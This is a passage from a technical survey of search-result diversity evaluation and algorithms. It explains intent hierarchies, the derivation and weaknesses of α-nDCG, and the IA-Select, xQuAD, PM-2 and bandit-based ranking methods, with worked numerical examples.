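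*Evaluating Search Result Diversity using Intent Hierarchies* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with "bobcat", a topic from TREC's 2010 diversity test. The topic had four official intents: two about buying and selling tractors made by the Bobcat company, one for the company's home page, and one about the wild animal. One system's top ten results covered all three company intents but missed the animal. Another system's covered the animal, the home page and one of the tractor intents. Both systems have a subtopic recall of 3/4, but only the second serves both people looking for the company and people looking for the animal.

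Wang and colleagues arranged the intents as a tree. The company and the animal are the top level, and the company then divides into tractors and the home page. Tractors in turn divide into the two official tractor intents. A page that is relevant to a narrow intent also counts as relevant to the broader ones above it, so assessors need not judge any pages again. Recall can then be calculated at each level:

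| Level | Intents | System that misses the animal | System that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | company, animal | 1/2 | 2/2 |
| Middle | tractors, home page, animal | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Bottom | the four official intents | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.92 |

Wang and colleagues grouped the intents of 250 TREC topics into such trees by hand, taking about three minutes per topic. The intents of 105 topics needed more than one level, and a flat list was enough for the rest.

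A tree does not show what share of users has each intent. TREC had published no shares for these topics, so Wang and colleagues gave the official intents equal weight and gave each broader intent the total weight of those below it. The Bobcat company therefore gets three quarters of the weight and the animal one quarter, only because the topic's writer divided the company into three intents. If the writer had also divided the animal into three, such as its habitat, diet and range, the two meanings would have equal weight, even though users would want the same things as before.

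## 2008: α-nDCG, a score that discounts repetition

Once assessors have marked which intents each page serves, a metric has to turn those marks into a score. Subtopic recall does not depend on the order of the top results, and nDCG does not penalize repetition. Clarke and colleagues added a penalty for repetition to nDCG and called the result α-nDCG. They derived the penalty from a model of what users want and how often assessors make mistakes, so readers can check each assumption behind it.

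### Needs and documents as sets of nuggets

The model represents both the user's need and the document as sets of nuggets. A nugget is a piece of information, or any other yes/no property of a document, that a user may want. For the query "UPS", a nugget could be a fact about power supplies, a form for tracking parcels, or the property of being the university's home page. The model therefore covers both people who want to read about a subject and people who want a particular site.

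A document is relevant if it contains at least one nugget that the user wants. Since neither set is known for certain, the model uses probabilities. Let u be the set of nuggets the user wants and d the set in the document. The chance that nugget i is in both is P(i in u) × P(i in d), and the document is irrelevant only if no nugget is in both. So

P(relevant) = 1 − Π [1 − P(i in u) × P(i in d)],

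where Π means multiplying together the terms for all the nuggets. If a document certainly contains two nuggets and the user has a 50% chance of wanting each, the probability of relevance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. Multiplying the terms like this treats the nuggets as independent, which causes trouble for ambiguous queries.

To estimate P(i in d), an assessor reads the document and decides whether it contains the nugget. If it does, the model sets the probability to α, a constant between 0 and 1 that represents the chance that the assessor is right. Otherwise the model sets the probability to 0, which assumes that negative judgments are always right. Clarke and colleagues admitted that this was crude, but thought it better than treating assessors as infallible. In *Novelty and Diversity in Retrieval Evaluation*, Kolla (2012) cites a finding that assessors agreed less than half the time about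 whether a document was on topic.

Estimating P(i in u) properly requires data on what users want. Without such data, Clarke and colleagues gave every nugget the same probability, γ.

### What a repeated nugget is worth

In the model, users stop wanting a nugget once a document has given it to them. Suppose assessors have marked a nugget as present in r of the documents ranked so far. The user still lacks it only if all r judgments were wrong, which has probability (1 − α)^r. The probability that the user still wants the nugget is therefore γ(1 − α)^r.

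A repeated nugget keeps some value in this model only because the earlier judgments may have been mistaken. If α is 1/2, there is a 50% chance that the first document marked as containing the nugget doesn't contain it, so a second such document is worth half as much as the first. The third such document is worth a quarter as much as the first, and the fourth is worth an eighth.

Putting these pieces together gives the probability that the document at position k is relevant to someone who has read everything above it:

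P(relevant at k) = 1 − Π [1 − γ · α · J(k, i) · (1 − α)^r],

where J(k, i) is 1 if assessors marked document k as containing nugget i and 0 otherwise, and r is counted separately for each nugget.

Clarke and colleagues then simplified the formula. When each nugget contributes only a small probability, multiplying out the brackets gives roughly the sum of the separate contributions, because the remaining terms multiply two or more small numbers together. Every contribution also contains the factor γα, which has no effect on how documents compare, so they dropped it. This left the gain of the document at position k:

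G(k) = Σ J(k, i) · (1 − α)^r.

A document gets 1 point for each nugget it contains that has not appeared earlier in the list, 1 − α for each that has appeared once, (1 − α)² for each that has appeared twice, and so on.

The simplification matters little for documents with few new nuggets but more for documents with many. If γ is 0.2 and α is 0.5, a document with two new nuggets has a 19% probability of relevance by the full formula and 20% by the sum. With ten new nuggets, the full formula gives 65% and the sum gives 100%. The simplified score therefore gives a document with ten new nuggets ten times the gain of a document with one, while the full formula would give it only about 6.5 times.

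The rest of the calculation follows nDCG, with log₂(1 + k) as the discount at position k.

### The Norwegian Cruise Lines example

Clarke and colleagues illustrated the score with a topic from TREC's 2005 test of question-answering systems, "Norwegian Cruise Lines (NCL)". The topic came with six questions: the names of the company's ships, which cruise line tried to take it over in 1999, the name of its private island, how the company ranked in size, why Grand Cayman turned away one of its ships, and what theme cruises it promoted. Clarke and colleagues treated each question as a nugget, ran the topic as a query on a collection of newspaper articles with a standard ranking formula, and labelled the top ten results a to j.

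Article a answers the takeover question and one other. Articles b and c answer only the takeover question, and d answers none of the questions. Article e, in fifth place, answers two questions that the first four don't, and g, in seventh place, is the only one that names the island. No article explains what happened at Grand Cayman.

With α = 1/2, article a has a gain of 2. Article b is the second to give the takeover answer, so its gain is 1/2, and c is the third, so its gain is 1/4. The ideal list starts with a, e and g, which have gains of 2, 2 and 1.

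| Position | Engine's order | Gain | Discounted total | Ideal order | Gain | Discounted total | α-nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 2 | 2.000 | a | 2 | 2.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | b | 1/2 | 2.315 | e | 2 | 3.262 | 0.710 |
| 3 | c | 1/4 | 2.440 | g | 1 | 3.762 | 0.649 |
| 4 | d | 0 | 2.440 | b | 1/2 | 3.977 | 0.614 |
| 5 | e | 2 | 3.214 | f | 1/2 | 4.171 | 0.771 |

The score falls while the results repeat information and recovers at article e. In the ideal list, articles a, e and g together answer every question that any of the ten articles answers. Clarke and colleagues still ranked the other articles after them, because those articles probably contain useful facts that the six questions don't cover, and because some of the judgments may be wrong.

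### What α controls

At α = 0, repetition costs nothing, and the score becomes ordinary nDCG with the number of nuggets in each document as its gain. At α = 1, a nugget earns credit only the first time it appears. The setting makes a large difference to the first three cruise articles:

| α | Gains of a, b and c | Score at position 2 | Score at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1, 1 | 0.807 | 0.832 |
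| 1/2 | 2, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.613 | 0.532 |

Setting α to 0 makes sense only in the simplified formula, where Clarke and colleagues dropped the factor γα. In the original model, it would mean that every positive judgment is wrong, so every document would have zero probability of being relevant.

This suggests that α combines two separate things, the accuracy of the assessors, which was its original meaning, and the penalty for repetition. Careful assessors bring α closer to 1 and so increase the penalty, even if readers don't mind repetition. Later work mostly abandoned the original meaning. Kolla reinterprets α as how far a document satisfies the user's wish for a nugget, and Golbus, Aslam and Clarke (2013), in *Increasing evaluation sensitivity to diversity*, use it to model the user's tolerance for redundancy. TREC simply set α to 0.5.

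That setting can still favour repetition. In Kolla's example, a search for "Christopher Reeve" with α = 0.5, the first article contains one nugget and has a gain of 1. The third contains three nuggets, two of which the list has already given, and has a gain of 1.75. The higher gain seems reasonable, since the third article also adds something new. But an article that only repeats three nuggets, each given once before, has a gain of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is also higher than the gain of 1 for an article whose only nugget is new. The article with the new nugget scores higher only if α is above 2/3, or above 1 − 1/m when the other article repeats m nuggets instead of three.

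Leelanupab, Zuccon and Jose (2011) identified this problem in *A Query-Basis Approach to Parametrizing Novelty-Biased Cumulative Gain* and proposed a safe threshold for α that differs from query to query. A follow-up, *A comprehensive analysis of parameter settings for novelty-biased cumulative gain* (2012), examined rankings submitted to TREC in 2009 and 2010 and found that the problem strongly affected systems at the top ranks. Setting α for each query made the scores more intuitive without making them worse at telling systems apart.

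### Why nobody computes the ideal list exactly

Normalising the score requires the list with the highest possible gain. Clarke and colleagues showed that finding this list is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. They used the minimal vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network such that every line touches at least one of them. In their argument, each point becomes a document, and each line becomes a nugget that appears only in the documents at its two ends. At α = 1, the ideal list collects all the nuggets in as few documents as possible, and those documents correspond to the smallest set of points. A fast way to find ideal lists would therefore also solve minimal vertex cover quickly.

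In practice, Clarke and colleagues built the ideal list greedily, by repeatedly adding the document with the highest gain given those already chosen. This method can miss the true ideal when no single order is best at every length, even if no documents tie. They wrote that ties were the only exception. Suppose page A contains nuggets 1 to 6, page B contains 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, and page C contains 4, 5, 6 and 9. At α = 1, the greedy method picks A and then B, without a tie. Those two pages contain eight of the nuggets, while B and C contain all nine. The discounted total is 7.26 for A and B and 7.52 for B and C, so a system that returned B and C would score 1.04, above the intended maximum of 1.

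Clarke and colleagues expected such cases to be unusual and gave any system that beat the greedy list a perfect score. Greedy choice can also limit the search systems themselves. In *MA4DIV*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained a system to score all the documents at once instead of picking them one by one, with α-nDCG as the training reward. Clarke and colleagues had intended α-nDCG partly as a goal that search systems could optimise.

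### The first experiment

For their main test, Clarke and colleagues used 75 question series from TREC's 2006 question-answering test. As in the cruise example, the subject of each series became a query and its questions became nuggets. When a question asked for a list, every correct answer became a separate nugget. They left out the last question in each series, which asked for any other information about the subject. The queries had 7 to 56 nuggets each, with an average of 17.12.

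The official judgments linked nuggets to documents in 3,243 cases but were incomplete because assessors had checked only part of the collection. Clarke and colleagues filled the gaps with text patterns that match likely answers. Measured against the official judgments, the patterns found 99% of the answers, but only 36% of their matches were correct. This result suggested setting α to 0.36, the only value in this work based on measured accuracy. That figure is only a rough estimate of how often the patterns would be right in other documents.

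In one test, Clarke and colleagues checked whether α-nDCG separates good orders from bad ones. They took all the relevant documents for each query and arranged them greedily to get the lowest α-nDCG they could. The resulting list would be perfect by a traditional score such as mean average precision, because every relevant document comes before every irrelevant one. Its α-nDCG was below 1 and fell further as α rose.

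In their other test, Clarke and colleagues compared an ordinary search with two versions of pseudo-relevance feedback, which adds words from the top results to the query and searches again. Feedback tends to find more documents like the ones already at the top, so they suspected that it would increase repetition.

At α = 0, both versions improved the results, and the gains were statistically significant at most of the list lengths tested. At α = 0.5 there was no measurable improvement, and at higher values feedback did worse than the ordinary search, but not significantly. So the experiment shows that the benefit of feedback disappears when repetition counts for less, but not that feedback does harm. In the earlier test by Zhai and colleagues, a similar technique had slightly raised subtopic precision. Still, the choice of score can change which search method looks better.

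### Diversity or just relevance?

A list can get a higher α-nDCG by covering more intents or by containing fewer irrelevant documents. Chandar and Carterette, in *Analysis of Various Evaluation Measures for Diversity*, separated the two effects by simulation. They used the judgments from TREC's 2009 test to build random rankings for every combination of low, medium or high relevance with low, medium or high diversity. They measured relevance by the share of the top ten documents that were relevant to any subtopic, and diversity by subtopic recall. Diversity explained 52% of the variation in α-nDCG and relevance explained 16%, so the score mostly measures what its designers intended.

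With real systems, relevance may matter more. Golbus and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Santos and colleagues that started from a good ordinary ranking. Diversifying it with the best available algorithms raised α-nDCG from roughly 0.35 to 0.45. Removing every irrelevant document, without diversifying, raised it to almost 0.6. No real system can remove irrelevant documents perfectly, so the second figure is an upper limit. But it suggests that a team might raise its α-nDCG more by improving its relevance estimates than by diversifying. This is compatible with the simulation's finding, because the simulation included combinations of relevance and diversity that real systems rarely produce. None of the 48 rankings submitted in 2009 had high relevance with low diversity, or the reverse.

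### Are nuggets independent?

Clarke and colleagues conceded that their assumption of independence is invalid when a query has several unrelated meanings. For example, someone who searches for "UPS" to track a parcel is less likely than other users of that query to want facts about power supplies. By contrast, someone interested in Norwegian Cruise Lines may welcome any fact about the company. Kolla also argues that independence suits underspecified queries but not ambiguous ones.

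Suppose half of the people who type "jaguar" want two facts about the car and the other half want two facts about the cat. One page contains both car facts, and another contains one fact about each. The first page is relevant to half of these users and the second to all of them. But if the nuggets were independent, each page would have a 75% probability of relevance, and α-nDCG gives both a gain of 2. The score can still reward diversity further down the list, since after a page with both car facts, a page about the cat earns more than another page with the same car facts. But it doesn't account for whether the nuggets on a page serve the same people or different people.

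### Are all nuggets equally wanted?

As with the "bobcat" topic, equal weights favour whichever meaning someone has divided into the most nuggets. A page with five nuggets about the University of Puget Sound has five times the gain of a page with one nugget about parcels. Clarke and colleagues recognised that an obscure meaning with many nuggets could distort the score, but left open whether this happens in practice.

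They also wanted a score that would be highest for the original order of the search engine's 2007 results for "UPS": two parcel pages, a power-supply article, a third parcel page and the university. With one equally weighted nugget per meaning and α = 1/2, that order scores 0.95 rather than 1, because the ideal order shows all three meanings before repeating any.

Later versions of the score fix this by adding weights. In the form that Golbus and colleagues give, the gain is

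G(k) = Σ wᵢ · gᵢ · (1 − α)^r,

where wᵢ is the probability that the user wants subtopic i and gᵢ is how relevant the document is to it. Suppose the weights are 70% for the parcel company, 20% for power supplies and 10% for the university, and that every page is fully relevant to its own meaning. The three parcel pages are then worth 0.7, 0.35 and 0.175, the power-supply article 0.2 and the university's page 0.1. Sorting these from highest to lowest gives exactly the engine's order.

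The fix depends on what the second parcel page contains. If the whole company counts as one nugget, an exact copy of its home page would also be worth 0.35 and would rank above the power-supply article. To prevent this, α would have to exceed about 0.71, or assessors would have to treat the home page and the tracking form as separate nuggets.

### Does repetition lose value at a steady rate?

The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4 also assumes that assessors' mistakes in different documents are unrelated. That is plausible for two articles by different journalists, but not for a page and its exact copy. If an assessor wrongly marks a nugget in the page, the copy lacks the nugget too, and the copy should get no credit. At α = 1/2 it still gets half credit. This is enough of a penalty that a list scores lower with the copy second than with the copy third, but the difference can be small. For a home page,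 its copy and a power-supply article, with one equally weighted nugget per meaning, the list scores 0.97 with the copy second and 1 with the copy third.

In other cases the penalty may be too harsh. Clarke and colleagues conceded that repetition can be useful, "perhaps by increasing the user's confidence" that the information is correct. A second document may also add details that nobody listed as nuggets. Two articles that name the cruise line's private island, for example, may each say something different about it. Clarke and colleagues argued that partial credit for repeated nuggets tacitly allows for both benefits, though the model includes neither explicitly. The online workers often chose a second article on the same aspect of a news story over one on a new aspect, which suggests that the benefits can be real.

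The score also uses the same α for every nugget, whether the intent behind it is navigational or informational. And it counts how many earlier documents contained a nugget but ignores how well they covered it, so a passing mention of the island lowers the value of the next article about it as much as a full description would. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of Diversity Evaluation Metrics*, Amigó, Spina and Carrillo-de-Albornoz (2018) tested α-nDCG against ten formal requirements. It failed four, including the one that concerns how well earlier documents covered a nugget.

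Two of the other failures were the missing weights and the lack of a penalty for adding irrelevant documents at the end of a list. The last was that under α-nDCG no document, however good, fully satisfies the user's interest in a nugget, so with α = 1/2 the tenth article to name the island still has a gain of about 0.002.

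## 2008 to 2012: algorithms that choose results for a mixed population of users

α-nDCG uses assessors' judgments of which intents each page serves, but a search engine has to choose its results using estimates. Between 2008 and 2012, researchers proposed several algorithms for doing this. Most of them start from a list of intents, and they differ in how many places they give a common intent.

*Diversifying Search Results* (Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2009) argues against dividing the places in a result list in proportion to the share of users with each intent. Its example is the query "Flash", which can mean the Adobe Flash player, the adventure hero Flash Gordon or a village in Britain. If 60% of users want the player, a proportional split gives it six of ten places, but once Adobe's official site fills one, the other five are largely wasted. The same applies to "jaguar" once the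 carmaker's home page is listed.

### The chance that the average user finds something useful

Agrawal and colleagues instead tried to maximise the probability that the average user finds at least one useful result. Their method needs two estimates. P(c) is the intent share of intent c, and V(d, c) is the probability that document d satisfies a user with that intent. They assume that, among users with the same intent, one document's success is independent of another's. The probability that a whole list fails such a user is then the product of the separate probabilities of failure, and the list S satisfies a share of all users equal to

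P(S) = Σ P(c) · [1 − Π (1 − V(d, c))],

where the sum runs over the intents and the product over the documents in S.

This formula explains the "Flash" example. If Adobe's site satisfies 95% of the people who want the player, only 3% of all users are still looking for it. Five more pages about the player can therefore raise the share of satisfied users by at most three percentage points.

A list can score well without covering every intent. If the available pages on the most common intent are all poor, the highest-scoring list may give every place to that intent. Exact copies of a page also score too highly because of the independence assumption, as they do in α-nDCG.

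### Submodularity and the greedy algorithm

Finding the best k documents is intractable, like finding the ideal list for α-nDCG. However, the objective is submodular, which means that a document adds no more to a larger collection than to a smaller one contained in it. Adding document e to the list S raises the objective by

Σ P(c) · V(e, c) · Π (1 − V(d, c)).

Each factor in the product is between 0 and 1, so a longer list can only shrink the product or leave it unchanged.

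The algorithm, IA-Select, builds the list greedily. For each intent c, it tracks U(c), the share of all users who have that intent and whom no result has yet satisfied. U(c) starts as the share of users with intent c. At each step, the algorithm adds the document d with the largest gain, Σ U(c) · V(d, c), then multiplies each U(c) by 1 − V(d, c). IA-Select applies Chen and Karger's rule of assuming that all earlier results failed, but adds explicit intents and their shares.

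Agrawal and colleagues give an example with two intents that have shares of 0.7 and 0.3. No document serves both intents. For the first intent, document d1 has a 50% chance of satisfying the user, d2 has 20%, d3 has 15%, and d4 to d7 have 5% each. For the second, d8, d9 and d10 each have a 33% chance.

| Place | U, first intent | U, second intent | Best gain, first intent | Best gain, second intent | Choice | Users satisfied so far |
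|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | d1, 0.350 | d8, 0.099 | d1 | 35.0% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | d2, 0.070 | d8, 0.099 | d8 | 44.9% |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.20 | d2, 0.070 | d9, 0.066 | d2 | 51.9% |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.20 | d3, 0.042 | d9, 0.066 | d9 | 58.5% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.13 | d3, 0.042 | d10, 0.044 | d10 | 63.0% |

IA-Select gives the less common intent three of the five places because the more common intent has one strong page and then much weaker ones. A proportional division would give the more common intent 3.5 places. Rounding up to four would satisfy only 57.3% of users, but rounding down to three would satisfy 62.7%, almost as many as IA-Select's list.

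When each document serves only one intent, as here, the greedy list is the best possible at every length. It may not be when documents serve several intents. Suppose two intents are equally common. Document 1 has an 80% chance of satisfying either kind of user, document 2 always satisfies the first kind and never the second, and document 3 does the reverse. IA-Select picks document 1 first because it satisfies 80% of users, while the others satisfy 50% each. Adding either of the others brings the total to 90%, but documents 2 and 3 together would satisfy everyone, so no single order is best for both one-result and two-result lists.

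Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved that greedy choice reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Adding all k documents of the best list to the current list would close the whole gap in value between the two. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those documents would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap, and k steps leave at most (1 − 1/k)^k, which is less than 1/e. The guarantee is 75% for two results and 65% for ten.

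The guarantee applies to the objective calculated from the estimates of V, so it holds even if those estimates are wrong. A system with bad estimates gets a list that is nearly optimal for that objective but not necessarily for its users.

### The comparison with commercial search engines

Agrawal and colleagues compared IA-Select with three unnamed commercial search engines. IA-Select reordered the top 50 results from one of them, using that engine's relevance scores and a classifier's estimates of which categories each query and page belonged to. The researchers scored the lists with intent-aware metrics, which calculate an ordinary score for each intent and average those scores, weighted by each intent's share.

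In the first experiment, on about 900 queries, IA-Select beat all three engines. But the algorithm and the metrics used the same intent shares, so the test favoured IA-Select, and Agrawal and colleagues warned readers to take the result "with a grain of salt".

In the second experiment, paid online workers supplied the intent shares and relevance ratings used for scoring, while IA-Select still used the classifier's shares. On 200 queries, intent-aware nDCG for the top five results was 0.869 for IA-Select and 0.860 for one of the engines. The gap was widest for the top two results, at 0.872 against 0.850. Agrawal and colleagues thought this was because engines often showed two pages from the same site first.

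A third experiment combined the workers' shares with the original relevance ratings, and IA-Select again beat all three engines, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on shared inputs. But the workers' shares were not fully independent of the classifier, which had suggested the categories.

### xQuAD: other queries as stand-ins for intents

IA-Select needs a fixed set of categories. Santos, Macdonald and Ounis (2010), in *Exploiting Query Reformulations for Web Search Result Diversification*, replaced the categories with sub-queries, which are more specific versions of what the user typed. For "UPS", these might include "UPS tracking" and "UPS battery". Their algorithm, xQuAD, repeatedly adds the document d with the highest value of

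(1 − λ) · P(d) + λ · Σ P(i) · P(d, i) · Π (1 − P(d′, i)).

P(d) is the document's estimated relevance to the original query, P(i) is the importance of sub-query i, and P(d, i) is the document's relevance to that sub-query. The product runs over the documents d′ already on the list.

The first part lets a page that matches the original query rank high even if it matches no sub-query. The second part is IA-Select's gain, with sub-queries instead of categories. A higher λ increases diversity here but reduces it in MMR.

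In July 2009, Santos and colleagues collected sub-queries from three major search engines. Some were suggestions shown in a drop-down list as the user types, and others were related queries displayed beside the results. xQuAD runs each sub-query as a separate search and uses the resulting relevance scores, so it never has to compare documents with one another.

They tested xQuAD on the 50 queries of TREC's 2009 diversity test, starting from three standard ranking formulas. To compare only the selection methods, they first gave xQuAD and a simulated IA-Select the official subtopics, which a real engine would not have. They then tried xQuAD with the search engines' suggestions. The table shows α-nDCG for the top ten results. For drop-down suggestions, it gives the range across the three engines.

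| Starting formula | Original ranking | MMR | IA-Select, official subtopics | xQuAD, official subtopics | xQuAD, drop-down suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.186 | 0.150 | 0.119 | 0.227 | 0.158–0.186 |
| DPH | 0.212 | 0.211 | 0.157 | 0.243 | 0.189–0.236 |
| Hiemstra's | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.118–0.127 |

With the official subtopics, xQuAD scored highest whichever of the three initial rankings it started from, but Santos and colleagues reported no statistically significant differences. With drop-down suggestions, it always improved on the weakest ranking, sometimes improved on DPH, and never improved on BM25. It generally did worse with related queries than with drop-down suggestions.

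IA-Select scored below the original ranking every time, probably because it has no term for relevance to the original query. It amounts to setting λ to 1, while the best λ for BM25 and DPH was only about 0.15. The simulation also replaced the classifier with text-matching scores, so it may have understated how well the original algorithm could perform.

In *Efficient Diversification of Web Search Results*, Capannini, Perego and colleagues (2011) ran both algorithms on the same 50 queries, with intents taken from search logs. At its best setting, IA-Select scored 0.215, about the same as the original ranking's 0.212, while xQuAD scored 0.242. These differences were not statistically significant either, but the order was the same.

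Santos and colleagues also tried weighting each sub-query by its number of Google results, but equal weights usually scored higher. The TREC test treated all subtopics as equally important, so this result is little evidence of whether weighting by real intent shares would help users.

### PM-2: places as parliamentary seats

Dang and Croft (2012), in *Diversity by Proportionality*, returned to the rule that Agrawal and colleagues had rejected. If 90% of the documents found for "java" are about the programming language and 10% are about the island, they consider a list with nine results about the language and one about the island more representative than a list with five of each.

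They borrowed the Sainte-Laguë method, which New Zealand uses to allot parliamentary seats. Places in the list are the seats, intents are the parties, and an intent's popularity is its votes. Each place goes to the intent with the highest

votes / (2 × places already won + 1).

With shares of 70%, 20% and 10% for the three meanings of "UPS", the first five places go as follows.

| Place | Parcel company | Power supply | University | Winner |
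|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | parcel company |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.10 | parcel company |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.10 | power supply |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | parcel company |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | tie |

If the tie goes to the university, this is the order the search engine used in 2007. The first ten places are split exactly seven, two and one.

The simplest version of the algorithm, PM-1, assigns each document to one intent and gives each place to the best remaining document for the winning intent. PM-2 allows a document to serve several intents. It may pick a document that matches the winning intent slightly less well if that document is also relevant to other intents, and a parameter λ controls this trade-off. It then divides the place among the intents according to the document's relevance to each. A page equally relevant to parcels and power supplies would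 count as half a place for each.

Dang and Croft tested the methods on 98 queries from the 2009 and 2010 TREC tests, using the official subtopics. On the 2010 queries, α-nDCG for the top 20 results was 0.324 for the original ranking, 0.407 for xQuAD and 0.455 for PM-2. PM-2's lead over xQuAD was statistically significant. On the 2009 queries, the lead was smaller (0.347 to 0.330) and not significant.

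Dang and Croft had no popularity figures and gave every intent the same weight, so a proportional list gave each intent an equal share of the places. This helps explain why a proportional method did so well on a score that penalises repetition. Their experiments support using the seat-allotting procedure to spread search results over intents, but they don't show whether an intent with a 90% share should get nine places out of ten.

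### When proportional lists serve users

The two approaches differ most when one intent is far more common than the others. Suppose 90% of users who type "java" want the language and 10% want the island, and every page has the same chance of satisfying a user who wants its topic. The table compares the ten results IA-Select would choose with a proportional list of nine pages about the language and one about the island.

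| Chance that one page satisfies its user | IA-Select: language, island | Users satisfied, IA-Select | Users satisfied, nine and one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10, 0 | 80.3% | 79.9% |
| 25% | 9, 1 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| 50% | 7, 3 | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| 90% | 5, 5 | nearly 100% | 99.0% |

When a single page is enough for 25% of the users interested in its topic, maximising the number of satisfied users happens to give a proportional list. When pages satisfy users more often than that, the proportional list has too many pages about the language. When they satisfy users less often, IA-Select includes no pages about the island. The best division therefore depends on both intent shares and how often a single result is enough.

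Capannini and colleagues objected to the first row, in which a known intent gets nothing. Their algorithm, OptSelect, requires the list to cover each intent in proportion to its share. It was faster for long lists, taking 14 milliseconds to choose 1,000 results from 100,000, compared with about 2.8 seconds for xQuAD and 4.1 for IA-Select. When choosing ten results from 1,000, all three took less than a millisecond. But a proportional list can still leave out a rare intent. With two intents and ten places, for example, the Sainte-Laguë method gives no places to an intent with a 4% share.

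A stronger argument against IA-Select's objective is that many users need more than one result. Welch, Cho and Olston made this criticism of earlier diversification methods in *Search Result Diversity for Informational Queries* (2011). Agrawal and colleagues had conceded that someone looking for opinions on a product needs several results, and that the objective would have to change for such users.

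Lim, Sanner and Guo (2012), in *On the Mathematical Relationship between Expected n-call@k and the Relevance vs. Diversity*, worked out how the need for several results affects the best balance between relevance and diversity. They showed that choosing documents greedily to maximise the chance of at least n relevant results is equivalent to MMR with

λ = n/(n + 1).

The weight on relevance is 1/2 if the user needs one result, 2/3 if they need two and 0.9 if they need nine, regardless of the length of the list. The derivation assumes that each document serves exactly one intent and that the list already contains about as many relevant documents as the user needs, so the formula is more useful for predicting the direction of the effect than for choosing an exact weight.

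*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) presents a related result from a mathematical model of recommendations. Diverse sets are often optimal when the model accounts for users consuming only the best few of the items they see, but the optimal set is homogeneous when it ignores that limit.

Even when users need several results, allocating places in proportion to each intent's share of users isn't necessarily the right rule. If every user needs three good reviews, a list of ten has room for three reviews for each of three intents, regardless of how common each intent is. The shares matter when the list is too short to meet everyone's needs or when individual results often fail to satisfy users, because extra places for the common intent can then help more people than a single page for a rare one.

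Proportionality can also serve to show readers a fair sample of what exists. Dang and Croft define an intent's popularity as the share of documents about it, not the share of users who want it. A list for "java" can therefore represent the available pages accurately and still include too few about the island for the users who want them, if many people search for the island but few write about it.

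### Learning from clicks without a list of intents

Radlinski, Kleinberg and Joachims (2008), in *Learning Diverse Rankings with Multi-Armed Bandits*, produced diverse lists without naming intents or estimating their shares. Their method learns the list for a single query from the clicks of successive users. It assumes that each user reads from the top, clicks at most one result and then leaves. It aims to maximise the share of users who click a result.

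A multi-armed bandit is a learning problem named after slot machines. A player has to find out which machine pays best while losing as little as possible on the others. Radlinski and colleagues ran a separate bandit learner for each place in the list, with documents as the machines. A learner receives a reward of 1 if the user clicks the document it chose, and 0 otherwise. If that document already appears higher in the list, the system shows an arbitrary different one instead, and the learner gets no reward.

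The results become diverse because a learner gets no reward from a user who has already clicked a higher result. Suppose 70% of people who type "jaguar" will click any page about the car and the other 30% any page about the cat. The first learner gets an average reward of 0.7 for a car page and 0.3 for a cat page, so it settles on a car page. The second learner would then get nothing for another car page, because everyone who wanted one has already clicked and left, but it would get 0.3 for a cat page. It therefore learns to choose cat pages, although the system has no information about what "jaguar" means.

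In effect, each learner trains on the users whom the earlier results did not satisfy, which is the group that IA-Select tracks with U(c). The method has a similar guarantee. For k places, n documents and T users, the expected number of clicks is at least 1 − 1/e of what the best fixed list would get, minus a loss from learning that grows in proportion to k√(T · n · log n). This loss grows more slowly than the number of users, so the loss per user shrinks towards zero. The guarantee holds even if users' interests change. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee a better fraction than 1 − 1/e.

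Radlinski and colleagues also tried a simpler method that shows every document a fixed number of times in first place, keeps the one with the most clicks, and then does the same for each later place. In simulations with 20 users, 50 documents and five places, both methods got more clicks than a ranking by popularity. With 1,000 trials for each document in each place, the simpler method nearly matched the best possible list. But this took 250,000 searches for one query, and the list never changes afterwards.

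This makes the basic form of the approach practical only for very common queries. *Ranked Bandits in Metric Spaces* later extended it to large collections by using similarities between documents. The reward also has the same limitation as IA-Select's objective, because it counts a user as satisfied after one click, whether they wanted several reviews or a home page.

### What the candidate pool has to contain

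All these methods choose from a pool of candidates, so they cannot return a result that the pool lacks. The same limit applies to choosing among a language model's samples. In experiments, IA-Select reordered 50 results (Agrawal et al.) and xQuAD reordered 1,000 (Santos et al.).

Dang and Croft measured the effect by grouping their queries according to the share of subtopics that the pool of 50 results covered. The table shows how many queries each method improved or made worse, and the average change in score, both measured by α-nDCG.

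| Subtopics covered by the pool | Queries | xQuAD: better, worse | xQuAD: change | PM-2: better, worse | PM-2: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than half | 39 | 31%, 33% | +6% | 28%, 36% | +8% |
| Half to three quarters | 27 | 74%, 22% | +19% | 67%, 30% | +24% |
| At least three quarters | 32 | 63%, 31% | +24% | 75%, 22% | +42% |

When the pool covered less than half of the subtopics, both methods worsened the results for more queries than they improved. PM-2 in particular can reserve a place for an intent that has no relevant page in the pool, then fill that place with an irrelevant page.

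These algorithms also need a good list of intents. When Dang and Croft generated intents by clustering related queries, many didn't match the official subtopics and some were unclear. With these intents, xQuAD's α-nDCG was 0.260, slightly below the original ranking's 0.264, while PM-2 scored 0.283. Some of the unmatched intents may have been reasonable but not listed by TREC's assessors, in which case the scores were too low.

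Enlarging the pool can make the results worse. Dang and Croft tried pools of 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 results, and all the methods they tested did best with 50. A larger pool may cover more intents, but it also contains more irrelevant pages that the algorithm can choose by mistake.

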